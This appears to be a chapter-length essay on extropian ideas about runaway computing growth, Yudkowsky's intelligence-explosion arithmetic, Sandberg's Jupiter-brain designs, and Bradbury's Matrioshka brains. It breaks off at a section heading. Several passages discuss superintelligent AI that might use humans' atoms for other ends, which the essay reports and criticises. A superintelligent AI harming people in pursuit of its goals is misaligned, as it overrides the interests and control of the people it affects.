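Moravec's robots convert matter because their neighbours force them to. In November 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a seventeen-year-old on the extropians' list, published an essay, "Staring into the Singularity", with an argument for runaway growth that does not depend on rivals. He reasoned that once computers do the research that makes computers faster, each improvement will bring the next one sooner. He announced the essay to the list in *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996) and summarised the argument ten days later in *Nanotechnology* (Yudkowsky, 1996), a message to someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine.

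### Three years to infinity

Yudkowsky started from the familiar observation that computers double in power every eighteen months. Human researchers set that pace, so he counted it as eighteen months of the researchers' own "subjective" time. If computers that match human researchers take over the work, the first doubling still takes eighteen months, but the computers then run twice as fast, so the next takes nine months and the one after that four and a half. The series 18 + 9 + 4.5 + ... adds up to 36 months, so three years after computers match human researchers, "computing power goes to infinity".

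To estimate when this would happen, he assumed that the brain performs 10¹⁷ operations a second and that the computers of 1996 performed 10¹². Closing that gap takes nearly 17 doublings, or 25 years, and adding the final three years gives a date of about 2025. An error of a factor of ten in either figure would move the date by five years. Yudkowsky's dates also differ between versions of the essay. The one Robin Hanson quoted in 1998 has doublings every two years and human-equivalent computers around 2035, while another, quoted in the blog post *Eliezer S Yudkowsky and Singularity*, gives 2021. The original wording may be lost, since a reader commenting on *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* could find no version from before 2000.

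Yudkowsky did not take the calculation literally. In the 1996 message he called his arguments "totally implausible". He considered them too optimistic because a dish of bacteria doesn't outweigh the world in four days, and too pessimistic because bacteria can't think.

Yudkowsky was right about the bacteria. On his schedule, the tenth doubling would take about a day and the twentieth about 90 seconds. Within each doubling time, the computers would have to design, build and start running on a new generation of hardware. Even Drexler's self-copying machine, which takes seventeen minutes to copy itself, would be too slow from the seventeenth doubling onwards.

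Energy would also run out. If each operation erased one bit, a computer that started at 10¹⁷ operations a second could double its speed about 100 times before it needed the Sun's whole output. Well before then, better designs would no longer be enough and the computers would need more matter, which Yudkowsky expected them to take. In 1998 he wrote that he would not be surprised if the next day's sunrise was the last before the Earth and Sun became computing elements. The extropians did not argue in detail until 2002 about how fast machines could do this.

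### How strong the feedback has to be

The argument is easier to test as an equation. Let C be the computing power that does the research. In ordinary exponential growth, C rises by a fixed percentage each year, so dC/dt = kC, where k is a constant. In Yudkowsky's argument the percentage itself rises in proportion to C, because faster researchers get more done in a year. This gives

dC/dt = kC²

If C starts at C₀, the solution is C = C₀/(1 − kC₀t), which becomes infinite when t = 1/(kC₀). The first doubling takes half of that time, the second a quarter, and so on, as in the series.

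*Sustained Strong Recursion* gives the example of a man who buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, spends the $500, and thinks he has discovered the power of compound growth. If he reinvested the interest at the same 5 per cent, his $10,000 would double about every fourteen years. Yudkowsky's computers resemble an account whose interest rate also doubles each time the balance does.

The feedback might be weaker than that. A more general equation is dC/dt = kC^(1+a), where a measures how strongly the growth rate depends on computing power. Yudkowsky's argument assumes a is 1. If the first doubling takes eighteen months, the outcomes are as follows.

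| a | First three doublings, in months | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18, 9, 4.5 | Infinite after 3 years |
| 0.5 | 18, 12.7, 9 | Infinite after about 5 years |
| 0.1 | 18, 16.8, 15.7 | Infinite after about 22 years |
| 0 | 18, 18, 18 | Exponential growth, never infinite |
| −0.5 | 18, 25.5, 36 | Ever slower doublings, never infinite |

The philosopher Toby Ord describes the same family of curves and notes that futurists took the word "singularity" from mathematics. The sign of *a* determines whether there is an explosion, but a small positive value would be hard to distinguish from zero for years. Exponential growth can also be slow. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, gives the example of a savings account that pays 1 per cent, which never makes its owner suddenly rich.

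Hardly anyone believes that growth would actually reach infinity. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found that economists tend to choose equations that rule it out. He thought this was a mistake, because an equation that ends in infinity may still describe growth accurately until something else limits it. The speed of light must eventually limit it, because the volume of space within reach can grow no faster than the cube of the time spent expanding, which is slower than any exponential growth in the long run. According to *Singularity as phase transition* (2011), Yudkowsky was later incredulous when someone asked him about infinite progress in finite time.

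### The challenge of 1997

Yudkowsky was less cautious in October 1997, when Ramez Naam, who worked at Microsoft, asked about limits in a thread called "Constraints on the 'singularity'". Naam accepted that superintelligences might be incomprehensible, but he thought known physics should at least allow some numerical estimates of what they could do. He wanted to know the most computing that a given volume could do, the most that the universe could do, and how long a power from Earth would need to spread across the galaxy.

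Yudkowsky (1997) replied with what he called a Continuing Challenge, in which anyone who wanted to place a physical constraint on the "Powers", Vinge's name for such beings, had to place it on him first. He then answered Naam's questions in turn, arguing first that negative matter would allow any amount of computing material in a given volume, because the total mass could be zero. He also argued that the universe could do infinite computation, since physical processes use real numbers, whose endless digits a clever being might exploit. On the question of the galaxy, he argued that general relativity made the speed of light "fundamentally arbitrary", so the Powers could fill the whole universe in no time.

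Sandberg (1997) objected that the challenge was useless unless the answers kept to known physics, or to extrapolations labelled as such. Otherwise Yudkowsky could always win by invoking "the pink unicorn force". He replied to the individual answers that if negative matter existed, empty space would decay into it, because that would release energy, and that quantum mechanics seems to rule out numbers of unlimited precision. He added that the speed of light is the same everywhere locally. General relativity permits some strange universes in which a traveller could reach any point in space and time, but Sandberg saw no reason to think we live in one.

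Naam (1997) agreed that nobody could be sure of any limit, but argued that technology grows quickly until it approaches the edge of current theory, then slows until someone produces a better theory. If so, growth comes in bursts, and forecasters have to estimate how far away the next bottleneck is.

Sandberg had the stronger argument. Physics may well be incomplete, but that should make us uncertain about the limits rather than lead us to expect them to vanish. Yudkowsky partly recognized this himself. He explained that mechanical nanotechnology wastes computing power because it takes thousands or millions of atoms to calculate the position of one. He gave the theoretical maximum as one atom calculated per atom used, but then asked whose theory that was.

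### Hanson's objections

The list returned to the subject in September 1998, when Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) spent two weeks discussing Vinge's claims. Hanson, an economist, doubted that faster processors lead to faster progress. He argued that growth had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years without human brains running any faster, and that the huge gains in processor speed over the past century had had little effect on growth. Hal Finney answered that computers might have been too weak to matter so far, and that their total power would overtake that of all human brains within decades. Hanson replied that even then the economy might double only every two years, which would be astonishing but perhaps not as fast as Vinge had in mind.

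Hanson called Yudkowsky's argument the closest he had seen to a coherent case for explosive growth, but he criticized it. He said it was unclear whether the pace was supposed to depend on the computing power of all humanity or only that of the people who design computers. The world's population had tripled since 1930, and the number of designers had also grown a great deal, but neither increase had brought a matching fall in the time computers took to double in power. He also did not expect that doubling the number of designers next year would halve the doubling time. He asked whether anyone had figures.

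In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported that doubling the density of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The philosopher David Thorstad also uses this trend as an example of improvements that get harder to find, according to *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis*.

These figures weaken Yudkowsky's argument less than they seem to. The density doubled more than twenty times over that period, so each doubling needed only about 14 per cent more research than the one before. If computers did all the research, each doubling of their speed would double the amount of research done, far more than the 14 per cent needed. In the equation, a would be about 0.8, and the series would add up to 42 months instead of 36.

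The main difficulty is the condition that computers do all of the research. If a tenth of the work still had to happen at human speed, research could never go more than ten times faster, however fast the computers became. Waiting for experiments and building factories could limit the pace in the same way. Damien Sullivan argued on the list that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, so past progress was not the work of unaided minds. He could see why this loop would give exponential growth, but not why it should become explosive.

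Yudkowsky largely conceded. He told Hanson that the passage illustrated positive feedback and was "not a technical argument in favor of it", and that the scenario was not plausible as it stood. It assumed that hardware could go on doubling forever and that AIs would have the same abilities as people. But he thought reality would be faster, because the scenario ignored nanotechnology, quantum computers and improvements in the quality of thought. He believed he could build a superhuman intelligence within five years if he had computing power equal to a human brain and the resources of a Manhattan Project, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. This claim expressed confidence in his own abilities, and nobody else on the list could check it.

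Vinge took the possibility of failure more seriously. He thought a very sudden takeoff was the most likely outcome, but the second most likely was no singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage the complex software it required.

### Could a machine get stuck?

Yudkowsky thought the best objection came from Max More, who had no doubt that people would build AI as intelligent as a human but saw no reason why it should then quickly become far more intelligent. *Re: Singularity-worship* (Yudkowsky, 1996) records a similar, earlier worry from a list member writing as Twirlip, who suggested in December 1996 that the curve of intelligence might "plateau at some universal point".

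In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) answered More with a different model, in which the hardware stays the same. A more intelligent program can rewrite its own code to be more efficient, and more efficient code makes it more intelligent. If each gain leads to an equal or larger one, the process takes off. If the gains shrink, the program stops improving, perhaps until someone gives it a faster computer.

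Yudkowsky conceded that because all humans have roughly the same intelligence, any mind might get stuck at about that level. He replied that evolution designed the brain and people have never been able to rewrite it, so the human level shows where evolution stopped, not where self-improvement would stop. He also argued that an AI with human abilities would already be well ahead of people, much as the chess champion Garry Kasparov would be if he could check a million moves almost instantly. He guessed that an AI would get stuck before reaching the human level, when it did not yet understand its own design, and then quickly pass that level. He thought the delay would probably last ten years at most.

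The reply about evolution is a good one, but it only removes a reason to expect machines to stall at the human level. It gives no reason to think they won't stall elsewhere, and Yudkowsky conceded several times in the same piece that More could be right.

### From haste to caution

Yudkowsky wanted the explosion to happen. The essay's "Interim Meaning of Life" was to reach the singularity as fast as possible. He thought smarter minds would be better at working out what is good, if moral questions have true answers. He was therefore sure that the Powers would be ethical, and concluded that he would survive and become one of them.

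By September 1998 Yudkowsky had lost part of that confidence. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998), he wrote that he had got large parts of the essay wrong. He still expected the Powers to be ethical, but he no longer believed that this ruled out "taking us apart for spare atoms", since efficiency might require it. He favoured going ahead anyway. He argued that every earlier generation had died, that humanity would certainly be gone in a billion years, and that it might as well die giving birth to something greater. This is a poor argument, because the same reasoning would excuse killing anyone who will eventually die.

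Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, was still in a hurry, but for a more conventional reason. He feared that a war fought with nanotechnology would sterilise the Earth, and he wanted a self-improving AI to arrive first, by 2010 or preferably 2005. He was ready to oppose or evade laws that got in the way. But he now wanted to share the result with as much of humanity as possible, and he counted billions of deaths as at least a partial failure. The Singularity Institute, a non-profit for building such an AI, began work in July 2000.

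The larger change came with *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), in which he asked how designers could make an AI benevolent. He now thought people would have to build kindness in. He later described everything he had written up to 2002 as obsolete. By the time of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), he held that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and that one indifferent to people might use their atoms for something else. He had accepted that fate in 1998 but was now trying to prevent it.

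### The forecast in 2026

Yudkowsky's hardware forecast held up well. In 2018 Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, ran a standard test at more than 10¹⁷ operations a second, about three years ahead of his schedule. But computing power did not go to infinity three years later. Summit had reached his estimate of the brain's speed but lacked software that could do research, the problem Vinge had feared.

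In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky treated the pace as an open question about how much a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, in which each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones and the reaction doubled every two minutes. A return below one produces a "fizzle". A return slightly above one produces a "combustion", with the world economy doubling perhaps every month to a year, and a return well above one produces an explosion. He argued for the explosion partly from human evolution, which did not seem to need exponentially more time for each large gain in intelligence. But even a reactor far above the threshold grows exponentially, so the comparison no longer involves infinity.

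The modern form of the argument resembles his answer to More, since it concerns software running on existing hardware. According to *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* (2025), AI software has probably been improving faster than the research effort needed to improve it has been growing, which is equivalent to a positive a. If AI systems did all the research, progress could therefore accelerate, and dramatically better systems might follow within months on a fixed amount of computing power. That limit is also an obstacle, because AI researchers need computers for experiments as well as for thinking.

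In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) tried to estimate the size of the effect. They imagined an AI company that replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This would produce 900 times as much thought, so under Yudkowsky's simple rule, eighteen months of progress would take about fifteen hours. Davidson and Houlden expected a much milder effect, which they called a significant additional acceleration. They acknowledged that their results depended heavily on guesswork and personal judgement.

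All these models begin at the point where AI can do all of the research, which it apparently could not yet do in early 2026. According to *Does AI speed up research* (2026), AI agents in March could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of a professional's work. Running an agent twice did not produce two weeks' worth, because the first run had already found most of the improvements the agent was able to find. This is a problem for Yudkowsky's series, which assumes that doubling the computing power doubles the research.

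## Sandberg: three giant computers and the physical limits on them

In 1997 Ramez Naam asked the extropians how much computing a given volume of space could do, and Yudkowsky answered that there might be no limit. Two years later Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, worked out what known physics allows in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. He found that a hypothetical "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

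### The fastest possible kilogram

The limit on speed comes from a theorem by Norman Margolus, who had helped to invent programmable matter, and Lev Levitin. Their paper *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* gives a limit on how quickly a physical system can change into a state that a measurement could reliably tell apart from the old one. If the system's average energy is E above its lowest possible energy, the change takes at least h/(4E), where h is Planck's constant.

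In quantum mechanics, a system can be in a mixture of several energies at once. Each energy contributes an oscillation, and higher energies oscillate faster. The state changes as the oscillations drift out of step. For an average energy E, the fastest case is an equal mixture of zero energy and 2E. The 2E part oscillates 2E/h times a second, so after h/4E seconds it has gone through half a cycle, and the system is in a distinct state. Earlier theorems limited the speed only by the spread of the energies, so they did not rule out arbitrarily fast change in a system with a low average energy but a very wide spread.

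Flipping a bit is a change of this kind, so a computer with energy E can flip at most 4E/h bits a second. Lloyd used the whole energy of a kilogram of matter, mc², which is 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. The total is the same whether the energy goes into one very fast processor or a great many slow ones. (It could be half as large, because Margolus and Levitin found that a system running through a long series of distinct states moves at half the speed of one flipping between two.)

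To put all its energy into computing, the laptop would have to turn its matter into radiation. Lloyd calculated that a litre of light with this much energy would have a temperature of nearly 600 million degrees and could store 2 × 10³¹ bits. He compared it to a thermonuclear explosion.

The Bekenstein bound, which Moravec had applied to a hydrogen atom, sets a much higher limit on storage. Quantum mechanics blurs positions and speeds, so a region of limited size and energy has only a limited number of distinguishable states. A sphere with a mass of M kilograms and a radius of R metres can hold at most 2.6 × 10⁴³ × M × R bits. For the laptop this is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits, 75 billion times what Lloyd's radiation would hold. Black holes reach the bound, but a one-kilogram black hole is so small that it would hold only 4 × 10¹⁶ bits, or about 5,000 terabytes, and it would evaporate almost at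 once.

Cooling the laptop would be impractical, because the heat from correcting errors could leave only through its surface. Lloyd found that the laptop would overheat unless fewer than about one operation in ten billion went wrong. Even then, it would have to take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun emits.

Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter is more relevant to computronium. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and flipped it 10¹⁵ times a second, about as fast as the electrical forces inside matter allow, the kilogram would perform 10⁴⁰ operations a second. A one-litre cube at 1,000 kelvin radiates about 3,400 watts, enough to carry away the heat from erasing 3.6 × 10²³ bits a second, so only about one operation in 3 × 10¹⁶ could erase a bit, and the rest would have to be reversible.

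Real computers fall far short of both figures. In *Consciousness as a State of Matter*, Tegmark (2015) put the best of them about 38 orders of magnitude below Lloyd's limit, because they use huge numbers of particles for each bit and leave most of their energy locked up as mass. The gap has since narrowed to 35 or 36 orders of magnitude. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, does about 10¹⁵ simple calculations a second on a card that weighs a little over a kilogram, and newer chips do several times more. To reach 10⁴⁰ operations a second, a kilogram of chips would have to become about 10²⁵ times faster, which would take 125 years if performance doubled every eighteen months. In *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, Sandberg (2018) thought that better algorithms might matter as much as faster hardware, and that their effect was hard to predict or bound.

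### Whether energy really limits speed

Lloyd's calculation treats each operation as a change to a new, distinct state. In *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, Jordan (2017) designed quantum computers that can perform many operations without reaching a new distinct state each time. The state of such a computer's clock is a wave spread over as many steps as the whole calculation contains, so the clock shows no definite time. By the time the wave has moved about twice its own width, the computer has carried out every step but passed through only about three distinct states. The time of each step is very uncertain, but the uncertainties are linked, so the steps still happen in the right order.

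The longer the calculation, the more steps such a computer can do per second for each joule it contains, with no upper limit. But in Jordan's design the clock needs another quantum bit for every step, so a long calculation takes a lot of hardware. He concluded that a true speed limit also requires a limit on how densely a computer can pack information and how fast signals can travel. Lloyd's energy argument alone therefore cannot rule out a one-kilogram, one-litre computer that exceeds 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, though Jordan's result does not show that such a computer is possible. Physicists still use the formula. For example, *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) points out that quantum computers already reach the limit if one counts only the energy of the interactions that operate their logic gates.

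Relativity offers another possible way around these limits. A traveller who accelerates away from a computer and comes back ages less than the computer does, so the answer seems to arrive sooner. In some solutions of Einstein's equations, the computer even has infinite time to run while its user waits a finite time. Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, found that quantum effects prevent this. For example, an accelerating traveller feels heat that increases with the acceleration, so the speed-up depends on how much heat the traveller can survive.

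The bound is very loose. At room temperature it allows the speed-up to double more than 10¹⁴ times a second, and an acceleration that strong would destroy any traveller long before the heat did. The bound also applies only to users with bodies. Borsten and Kim note that a mind stored as data could travel as a light signal and experience no time. A stored mind could get much the same benefit by switching itself off until the answer was ready.

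### Density, speed, heat and delay

Sandberg was more interested in computers the size of a planet or larger. The extropians called these Jupiter brains, a name he thought Perry Metzger had probably coined. In *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, Sandberg (1999) argued that physics constrains intelligent beings whatever they want, so we can say something about their computers without knowing their purposes.

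A faster computer has to be smaller if its parts are to work together. Sandberg compared the time a signal needs to cross a system with the time one of its elements needs to act. In a human brain, both take roughly a thousandth of a second. Since the whole brain reacts in about a tenth of a second, he estimated that a mind of human speed could spread over 30,000 kilometres if its signals travelled at the speed of light. A mind a million times faster would have to fit into 30 metres. Larger minds might be possible if they divided tasks as the brain does, with fast local systems doing most of the processing and slower ones stepping in when necessary.

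Denser matter would help with both storage and speed. Sandberg used Drexler's estimate of about ten atoms per bit, or 5 × 10²¹ bits in a cubic centimetre. The same volume of crushed matter from a white dwarf star might hold 10²⁹ bits, with two kinds of carbon nucleus standing for 0 and 1. He gave a limit of 10⁴⁰ bits for nuclear matter, which is found in neutron stars. This is about a hundred times too high, since a cubic centimetre of nuclear matter contains only about 10³⁸ protons and neutrons. He had put its density at 10¹⁷ grams per cubic centimetre, but that number is correct in kilograms per cubic metre. Nuclear matter could also switch much faster than molecules, which start to break apart above about 10¹⁵ changes a second. Nuclear reactions take around 4 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds.

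A dense computer is hard to cool. Sandberg calculated that a solid ball producing one watt of heat per cubic metre would reach 1,000 kelvin at its surface if its radius were 170 kilometres. If it produced as much heat per cubic metre as a human body, it would get that hot at a radius of about 120 metres. Radiators or a more open structure would allow a bigger machine, but signals would have to travel farther.

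Even a reversible computer has to correct errors. Cooling it sharply reduces errors caused by heat, but not those caused by cosmic rays and faulty programs. Correcting these remaining errors produces heat, and a cold surface radiates very little of it, so the largest possible computer may be warm. With molecular memory and one non-thermal error a second for every million bits, Sandberg's formula gives a best temperature of about 480 kelvin, well above the boiling point of water.

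Gravity also limits a computer's size. Sandberg estimated that the pressure at the centre of a solid diamond ball would crush its chemical bonds if the radius exceeded 9,760 kilometres, about one and a half times the Earth's. Halving the density would double the possible radius and allow four times the mass, but signals would take twice as long to cross the ball.

### Zeus and Uranos

Sandberg finished with three designs that make these choices differently. Some of his figures are wrong by many powers of ten, so the table also gives corrected ones.

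| | Zeus | Uranos | Chronos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Cold diamond ball | Dyson sphere | Ball of quark matter |
| Mass (kg) | 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10³⁵ |
| Bits stored, Sandberg | 10⁴⁷ | 10⁵² | 5 × 10⁶¹ |
| Bits stored, corrected | 7 × 10⁴⁵ | 2 × 10⁵⁰ | Black hole |
| Operations a second, Sandberg | 10⁴⁹ | 10⁵¹ | 10⁸⁵ |
| Operations a second, corrected | 5 × 10⁴⁰ | 2 × 10⁴⁵ | Black hole |
| Bit erasures a second, Sandberg | 2.6 × 10³² | 7.9 × 10⁴⁵ | 7 × 10⁵³ |
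| Bit erasures a second, corrected | 2.6 × 10³² | 3 × 10⁴⁶ | Black hole |

Zeus has a radius of 9,000 kilometres, just below the size at which gravity would crush it, and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. Sandberg gave each processor 100 links. Only one of these runs a long way, but the long links still take up about 2,200 times as much room as the processors. He therefore put the processors in a layer 1,350 metres thick at the surface and filled the interior with optical connections.

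Each processor is 0.3 millimetres across, the distance light travels in the trillionth of a second that one operation takes. Sandberg counted 5 × 10³⁷ of them, but the layer has room for only 5 × 10²⁸, and even the whole ball could hold no more than about 10³². He expected each one to be a cluster of many smaller processors, so the corrected speed in the table may be much too low. Even so, it matches the combined speed of 5 × 10²³ human brains, using Yudkowsky's 1996 estimate of 10¹⁷ operations a second per brain.

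Sandberg kept Zeus at four kelvin, one degree above the background temperature of space, to reduce the energy needed to erase bits, but a body this cold radiates very little heat. Zeus could shed only ten billion watts, the electrical output of about ten large nuclear reactors, from a surface twice as big as the Earth's. This limit would let it erase a bit in at most about one of every 200 million operations. It would also need a very good sunshade, or an orbit some 6,000 times as far from the Sun as the Earth's, to avoid absorbing more sunlight than it could radiate.

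Sending messages would use up the same small budget. If all of a signal's energy turned into heat, each link in Zeus could carry only about 70 bits a second. Sandberg expected the builders to recover most of that energy, so the real rate could be higher. He overcounted the links by a factor of a billion, which made this problem look a billion times worse. Zeus would be easier to run than he thought, though much less powerful.

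Uranos is a Dyson sphere around a star like the Sun, with a radius equal to the Earth's distance from the Sun. Sandberg's design uses all the matter in the solar system outside the Sun, except hydrogen and helium. At the density of diamond, that is enough for about 2 × 10³³ processors of the kind in Zeus, but Sandberg gave the number as 10³⁹. A message between two distant processors would take eleven minutes on average.

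Uranos's advantage is its power supply. Sandberg assumed that it would turn 30 per cent of the star's light into useful power, which he gave as 3 × 10²⁵ watts. The result should be 1.2 × 10²⁶ watts, based on the figure for the Sun's output that he used elsewhere in the paper. He also wrote that Uranos could erase 10²² times as many bits as Zeus, but his own numbers give a ratio of 3 × 10¹³, or about 10¹⁴ with the corrected power.

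On Sandberg's figures, Uranos could erase a bit in only about one operation out of 100,000, so it would have to compute almost entirely reversibly. On the corrected figures, it has enough power to erase about 15 bits per operation, so it could use ordinary irreversible logic if its processors came close to the Landauer limit. It is short of matter rather than power. Sandberg suggested keeping machines like Zeus in orbit outside it as cold stores of information, and Robert Bradbury's nested shells would use the waste heat.

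### Chronos

Chronos is built from a globular cluster, a ball of several hundred thousand stars. Its builders steer the stars so that half escape and the rest fall together, then pack 250,000 solar masses into a ball with a radius of 100 kilometres. It runs at about a billion degrees, on energy from small black holes that turn matter into radiation. Sandberg's figure of 10⁸⁵ operations a second is about a twenty-fifth of Lloyd's limit for that much mass. Only about one operation in 10³¹ could erase a bit, so the computer would have to be almost perfectly reversible and almost free of errors.

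The ball would also be a black hole. A non-rotating mass M collapses into one if it fits inside a radius of 2GM/c², where G is the gravitational constant. For Chronos this radius is 7.4 × 10⁸ metres, which is slightly more than the Sun's radius and more than 7,000 times the ball's.

Sandberg knew that something would have to hold Chronos up, and he relied on rotation. A rotating black hole with angular momentum L has a horizon of radius

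m + √(m² − a²), where m = GM/c² and a = L/Mc.

If a is larger than m, the square root has no real value and there is no horizon, so a body spinning fast enough need not become a black hole. For Chronos, m is 3.7 × 10⁸ metres. But no part of the ball can move faster than light, so a cannot be larger than the ball's radius, which is 10⁵ metres. Even at the fastest possible rotation, a would be about 3,700 times too small to remove the horizon, which would shrink by around 13 metres.

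Sandberg mentioned electric charge as an alternative to rotation, and it enters the formula in the same way, but it works no better. The charge needed would produce an electric field at the surface about 30 million times stronger than the field at which empty space starts to produce electrons and positrons, and these particles would neutralise the ball.

Part of the problem comes from the mistake over units, which led Sandberg to make Chronos several hundred times denser than an atomic nucleus. Even at normal nuclear density, the ball would have a radius of about 800 kilometres, still far inside the horizon. This much mass can avoid collapse only if its average density is below about 3 × 10⁸ kilograms per cubic metre, which is typical of a white dwarf.

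The builders could instead divide the same mass among 125,000 neutron stars, each twice as heavy as the Sun. These would contain as many protons and neutrons as Chronos, so they could in principle store as much. They would have far more surface for cooling, but signals between them would take longer. Sandberg himself raised this possibility and conceded that Chronos might not be worth building.

### Turning the solar system into neutronium

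The extropians had already argued about a smaller version of Chronos. In August 1997 Dan Clemmensen suggested getting the most computing from the solar system's mass by turning as much of it as possible, including the Sun, into neutronium, the matter of neutron stars. Sandberg replied that neutronium might be "too fuzzy to sustain structure", but he had a hunch that quark matter would work. The following April Clemmensen explained that squeezing the solar system together would cut the delay between processors, though he added that it would probably be bad for anyone else still living there.

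Chuck Kuecker asked how anyone would tell the parts of such a computer apart, and whether neutronium was stable outside a star. It isn't, because without a star's gravity the neutrons would fly apart, and a free neutron decays in about fifteen minutes. Clemmensen answered that only the crust would compute, since matter there still has separate nuclei, and that the rest would serve as ballast. He had taken the idea from *Dragon's Egg*, Robert Forward's novel about life on a neutron star, and called it idle speculation. He expected the crust to be a thousand times denser than ordinary nanotechnology, and a thousand times faster because signals would travel shorter distances. The two figures are inconsistent, since the parts of matter a thousand times denser are only ten times closer together. For them to be a thousand times closer, the matter must be a billion times denser, and a neutron star's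 crust does contain matter that dense.

In March 1999 Billy Brown objected that neither the Sun nor the whole solar system has enough mass to make a neutron star. This is true of natural collapse, which requires a stellar core of about 1.4 times the Sun's mass, but an artificial neutron star could be much lighter. Theorists put the smallest stable neutron star at about a tenth of the Sun's mass, so if a superintelligence could compress the Sun far enough, gravity would hold it together. Nobody knows how to compress it that far. A crust with one per cent of the Sun's mass would have about seven times the combined mass of the planets.

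Heat is a stronger objection. A neutron star has a radius of only about twelve kilometres, so it would have to be at around a million degrees to radiate as much power as Uranos uses. Erasing a bit at that temperature takes about 2,500 times as much energy as it does in Uranos. Building the computer would also use up the Sun, so its builders would need another source of power. Neutronium would suit a mind that needed very short delays and hardly ever erased anything, but for most other purposes the Sun is more useful left intact.

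Bradbury had argued that gravity limits the scale of computing devices. Brown (1999) replied in *Ultimate Limits to Computation* that gravity does not restrict the total amount of computing very much. He proposed millions of separate computers, each wrapped around a small black hole that would power it, spread over a few tens of light years so that they would not collapse together. He argued that most hard problems do not need all the computers to stay synchronised, and that a civilisation would have many things to think about at once. This design avoids the limit on mass but gives up the single mind that made a Jupiter brain attractive, since a message might take thirty years to reach the far side of the constellation.

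### Is there a best arrangement of matter?

In *Why "Computronium" is really "Unobtanium"* (2011), the physicist Suzanne Gildert questioned whether any material could deserve the name computronium. She argued that the computing power of a piece of matter depends on the task. A game that updates every pixel separately runs best on thousands of small processors. Finding the hundredth number in a sequence where each number depends on the one before would make use of only one of those processors.

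Gildert argued that having matter rearrange itself for each task would not solve the problem, because rearranging would take time and energy and would require knowing the tasks in advance. She also did not think it helped that a simple universal computer can run any program, since an abacus can do a company's accounts too. She pointed out that a helium atom "computes" its own energy levels with far fewer resources than a laptop needs to simulate them. Matter is most efficient at doing what it would have done anyway, and making it do anything else takes extra resources.

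A writer at the blog Futurismic thought Gildert had made a good case, but one reader complained that she had attacked a straw man. The reader defined computronium as the densest computer that anyone can build from matter, and said Gildert had ignored reversible computing, quantum computing and Lloyd's work. Another reader regarded computronium as a goal that nobody would reach, but thought computers could improve a lot on the way.

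Lloyd agrees with Gildert that the task matters. He wrote that calculations with many independent parts favour a large computer with its energy spread evenly, while step-by-step calculations favour a compact one. With energy spread evenly, each bit in his ultimate laptop flips about 10¹⁹ times a second, so the laptop could work through Gildert's sequence at no more than about 10¹⁹ steps a second, with nearly all of its 10³¹ bits idle. Compressing it would make it faster at this task but reduce its memory. Sandberg's designs differ for similar reasons, since Zeus is better for storing information efficiently and Uranos for erasing it quickly.

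Gildert is therefore right that no single arrangement is best for everything, but this is a weak reason to expect matter to stay unconverted. Even if a general-purpose block of atomic computers were so badly suited to some task that it ran a million times slower than Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter, it would still be about 10¹⁹ times as fast as a kilogram of today's chips. An owner with a whole planet to convert could also build several kinds of computer and give each the work that suited it.

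## Bradbury: nested computing shells around a star

Uranos, Sandberg's computing Dyson sphere, has one shell and discards its waste heat. Robert Bradbury wanted to reuse that heat, so between 1997 and 1999 he designed a computer made of several shells around a star, each running on the waste heat of the one inside it. He named it the Matrioshka brain, after Russian nesting dolls.

In *A minor point on the history of Matrioshka Brains* (2004), Bradbury traced the idea to Dyson's swarm of collectors, Drexler's molecular machines and his training in microbiology, where one organism may live on what another gives off. He had also read that an idea needs a memorable name, such as "black hole".

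### Materials and claims

A Matrioshka brain would run on the Sun's whole output, 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Like Uranos, it would use the solar system's solids, about 10²⁶ kilograms, which the builders could get by taking the planets apart. Bradbury's paper *Matrioshka Brains* (1999) also allowed for brains that run on power beamed from other stars or on their own fusion or antimatter reactors.

Each shell would orbit as close to the star as its material could stand, to keep signal delays short. *Reversible computing & MBrains* lists possible materials roughly from hottest to coldest operating temperature, beginning with titanium carbide, aluminium oxide, diamond and silicon carbide and ending with silicon, organic compounds and high-temperature superconductors. Titanium carbide melts above 3,000 kelvin, ordinary silicon chips fail well below 600, and a typical high-temperature superconductor has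 to stay below about 93. Using many materials would also make better use of the elements in the solar system, though Bradbury suspected there would be too little material for some shells, such as one of gallium arsenide. He expected the radiators and cooling fluid to weigh far more than the computers.

In *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, Bradbury (1999) claimed that a single shell might use about 30 per cent of a star's energy, while nested shells might use 80 to 90 per cent. He also claimed that the whole brain would have 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ times the thinking capacity of the human population.

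The second claim was cautious. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the six billion brains of 1999 used about 1.2 × 10¹¹ watts. The Sun's output is 3 × 10¹⁵ times as much, so computers no more efficient than neurons would roughly reach Bradbury's range. With the same solar power, computers at the Landauer limit and room temperature would have about 2 × 10²⁰ times the computing capacity of those brains, assuming one erasure per operation and Yudkowsky's 1996 estimate of the brain's speed.

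### Capacity against delay

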